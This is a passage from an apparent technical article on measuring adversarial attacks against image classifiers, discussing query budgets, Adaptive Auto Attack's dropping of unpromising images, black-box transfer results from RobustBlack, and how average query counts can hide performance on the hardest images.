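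$$\frac{S(q+n)-S(q)}{1-S(q)}.$$

This formula excludes the images that broke early, so only the upper part of the success curve matters. If Attack A has not succeeded after 100 queries, its chance of succeeding later is zero. Attack B is certain to succeed with another 5,800 queries if the first 200 were not enough. When HopSkipJump had not broken an image on ResNet-50 in the first 1,000 queries, the chance that another 4,000 would be enough was only 1 in 181.

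An attacker with one image can also switch attacks. Using A for 100 queries and then B, if necessary, takes 100 queries on each of the 95 easy images and 6,100 on each of the five hard ones. That averages 400 queries per image, compared with 490 for B alone, and it breaks every image. An attack that is slow on easy images can therefore be useful as a second attempt, and its important results are those on the images the first attack failed to break.

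### Estimating how many images a model withstands

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. An evaluator estimating it can't leave out the hard images, because every image that survives the attack counts as robust, and a weak attack therefore makes the classifier look safer than it is. The number of queries hardly matters for this purpose, since an image first mislabeled on query 50,000 lowers the estimate as much as one mislabeled on query 5.

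The evaluator does have to divide a limited amount of computation among the images, and it can pay to spend less on those that seem least likely to break. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tried this with a white-box attack, measuring its cost in iterations instead of queries. (This is a different group from the one that developed DPAttack.)

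Adaptive Auto Attack restarts several times from new starting points. Before each restart, it sorts the images by margin loss, which is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the correct one. A low value means the image is still far from being misclassified, and the attack drops the images with the lowest values. It drops none at first, then increases the share dropped by 10 percentage points at each restart until it reaches 90%, and finally raises it to 97%. The remaining images get more iterations, rising from 25 per restart to 50.

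Liu and colleagues tested whether hard images can be identified by their loss. They ran an existing attack on five defended models and called an image hard if it survived 2,000 iterations. The other images moved up the loss ranking as the attack went on. In their example, these images were in the top 60% after 100 iterations and later in the top 5% or even the top 0.1%. This supports dropping few images early and many later, though the ranking is only a rough guide.

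In the main test, Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 defended models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks, run in sequence, each on only the images that survived the previous ones. The difference averaged about 0.1 percentage points, or ten images in 10,000, and Adaptive Auto Attack typically needed about a tenth as many passes through the network. The images it drops still count as robust, so it must have broken more of the others than AutoAttack did.

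Some of the improvement comes from better starting points, a separate part of the method. Liu's group also added the dropping rule alone to four attacks that already had those starting points, with 500 iterations allocated per image. The rule lowered robust accuracy by 0.04 to 0.40 points on three models and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on a fourth, Feature Scatter.

An invented example shows when dropping images improves the estimate. An evaluator has 100 images, of which 60 have survived a first pass, and enough computation for another 6,000 iterations. The evaluator can either give each survivor 100 iterations or drop the 30 with the lowest loss and give the other 30 images 200 iterations each.

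If eight of the 30 more promising images would break after another 150 iterations, the result depends on whether any of the unpromising images can break too. In the last row of the table, ten of the unpromising images would break after another 80 iterations.

| Images that can still break | True robust accuracy | Estimate with 100 iterations each | Estimate after dropping 30 images |
|---|---|---|---|
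| Eight promising ones | 52% | 60% | 52% |
| Eight promising and ten unpromising ones | 42% | 50% | 52% |

Dropping the unpromising images gives the right answer for the same computation if none of them can be broken. If some can, dropping them leaves ten breakable images counted as robust. More computation wouldn't correct this, because all the extra iterations would go to the 30 images that remain. Giving every survivor the same 150 iterations would produce the correct 42%, using at most 9,000 iterations in total.

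Misleading gradients could cause this problem, since an image might keep a low loss even though a different search would find a successful attack. But they don't always make the dropping rule harmful. Liu and colleagues suspect that Feature Scatter hides useful gradients, yet dropping images helped most on that model.

An evaluator can test for the problem by picking 100 of the dropped images at random and attacking them thoroughly, preferably with an attack that doesn't follow the gradient. If none of them breaks, the evaluator can be 95% confident that this attack would break fewer than 3% of the dropped images. If the evaluator dropped 4,000 of 10,000 images, up to about 120 of them could still be breakable. That is 1.2 points of robust accuracy, more than ten times the average difference between Adaptive Auto Attack and AutoAttack.

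### When almost every image is hard

The hardest 5% of images means something very different on a model that withstands most attacks. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested black-box attacks on ImageNet networks, mostly with a small $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255. One of the strongest transfer attacks was LGV, which trains a surrogate for longer at a high learning rate and builds adversarial examples on several versions saved along the way. LGV succeeded on 87.39% of the images against an undefended network but only 2.17% against a network with a defence from 2020.

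(The undefended network was a ResNet-50, and the defended one was probably the smaller ResNet-18. The difference in design can't explain much of the drop, because LGV succeeded on only 2.92% of the images against a ResNet-50 with the same defence.)

On the undefended network, LGV failed on 12.6% of the images, so any hardest 5% would be an arbitrary selection from its failures. On the defended network, it failed on 97.8%, so 5% chosen from those would be almost the same as a random sample of the whole test set. LGV makes no exploratory queries, so query counts can't separate the tied images.

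The few images that LGV did break, at most 108 of the 5,000 in the test set, are much more informative. Researchers could look for what these images have in common, or check whether other attacks break the same ones. On the defended ResNet-50, TREMBA, which combines surrogates with queries, succeeded on 3.56% of the images. Together, LGV and TREMBA could have broken from 3.56% to 6.48%, depending on how many images both attacks broke.

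Many of the images that survived LGV were still vulnerable to other attacks. On the same network, Square Attack succeeded on 16.05% of the images and AutoAttack on 43.84%. LGV therefore failed on at least 40.9% of the images even though each had an adversarial example within the distortion limit.

Square Attack's own hardest 5% changes just as much from one network to another. On undefended Inception-v3, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05, it failed on only 0.3% of the images, so its hardest 5% were almost all images it broke late. On the defended ResNet-50, with the smaller limit, it failed on about 84%, so its hardest 5% were all failures. A difference between the tail means on these two networks would mostly reflect the query budget assigned to failures.

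The choice of surrogate models can also change which images are hard. BASES, which uses a group of surrogates, succeeded on 1.26% of the images against Swin-L, a strongly defended network. When Djilani and colleagues used surrogates trained to resist attacks, its success rate rose to 12.55%. Against an undefended ResNet-50, such surrogates lowered the success rate to 17.94%, from 81.08% with ordinary ones. An attacker who doesn't know how well the target is defended can therefore make most images hard by choosing the wrong surrogates.

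A larger query budget may separate some of the tied images. Doubling the budget raised TREMBA's success rate from 32.67% to 37.79% on a robust ResNet-50, probably with a larger distortion limit of 16/255. BASES's rate rose only from 13.76% to 14.05%, so doubling its budget would separate very few of the images it fails on.

### Ranking attacks as search methods

Researchers who want to know which attack searches better need results on images across the whole range of difficulty. In their 2023 survey of black-box attacks, Suya and colleagues complain that evaluations typically report only success rates and query counts, not how success varies across examples and tasks.

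Their evidence mainly concerns tasks and settings. Almost all transfer attacks succeed on ordinary networks if the distortion limit is large enough, which makes the attacks hard to compare. When the group halved the limit to 8/255, some success rates fell below 60% and the attacks' relative performance could change. The measure of effort also affected the ranking. With equal numbers of iterations, the attack SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same amount of time.

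These tests show that a ranking from an easy setting may not hold in a harder one. To learn whether attacks differ on the hardest images within a single setting, the group would still need to compare results image by image.

The same survey's comparison of query attacks shows how much an average can hide. The attacker has four surrogate models. Square Attack doesn't use them, but Hybrid-Square, the group's own attack, first tries adversarial examples made on them, then runs Square Attack on the images where those examples fail.

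| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

Hybrid-Square needs about a twentieth as many queries as Square Attack on average. But suppose that the examples made on the surrogates work immediately for 95% of the images, and that Square Attack then takes its usual average of 2,317 queries on each of the other 5%. Counting one query per image for the first attempt, the average is

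$$1+0.05\times 2{,}317\approx 117.$$

The reported average is therefore consistent with no improvement on the last 5% of images. If fewer examples transferred, Hybrid-Square must have needed fewer than 2,317 queries on the rest, either because those images were easier or because the surrogates helped there too. Someone collecting adversarial examples saves the same number of queries whether or not the surrogates helped on the last 5%, but it matters to an attacker whose only image is among them.
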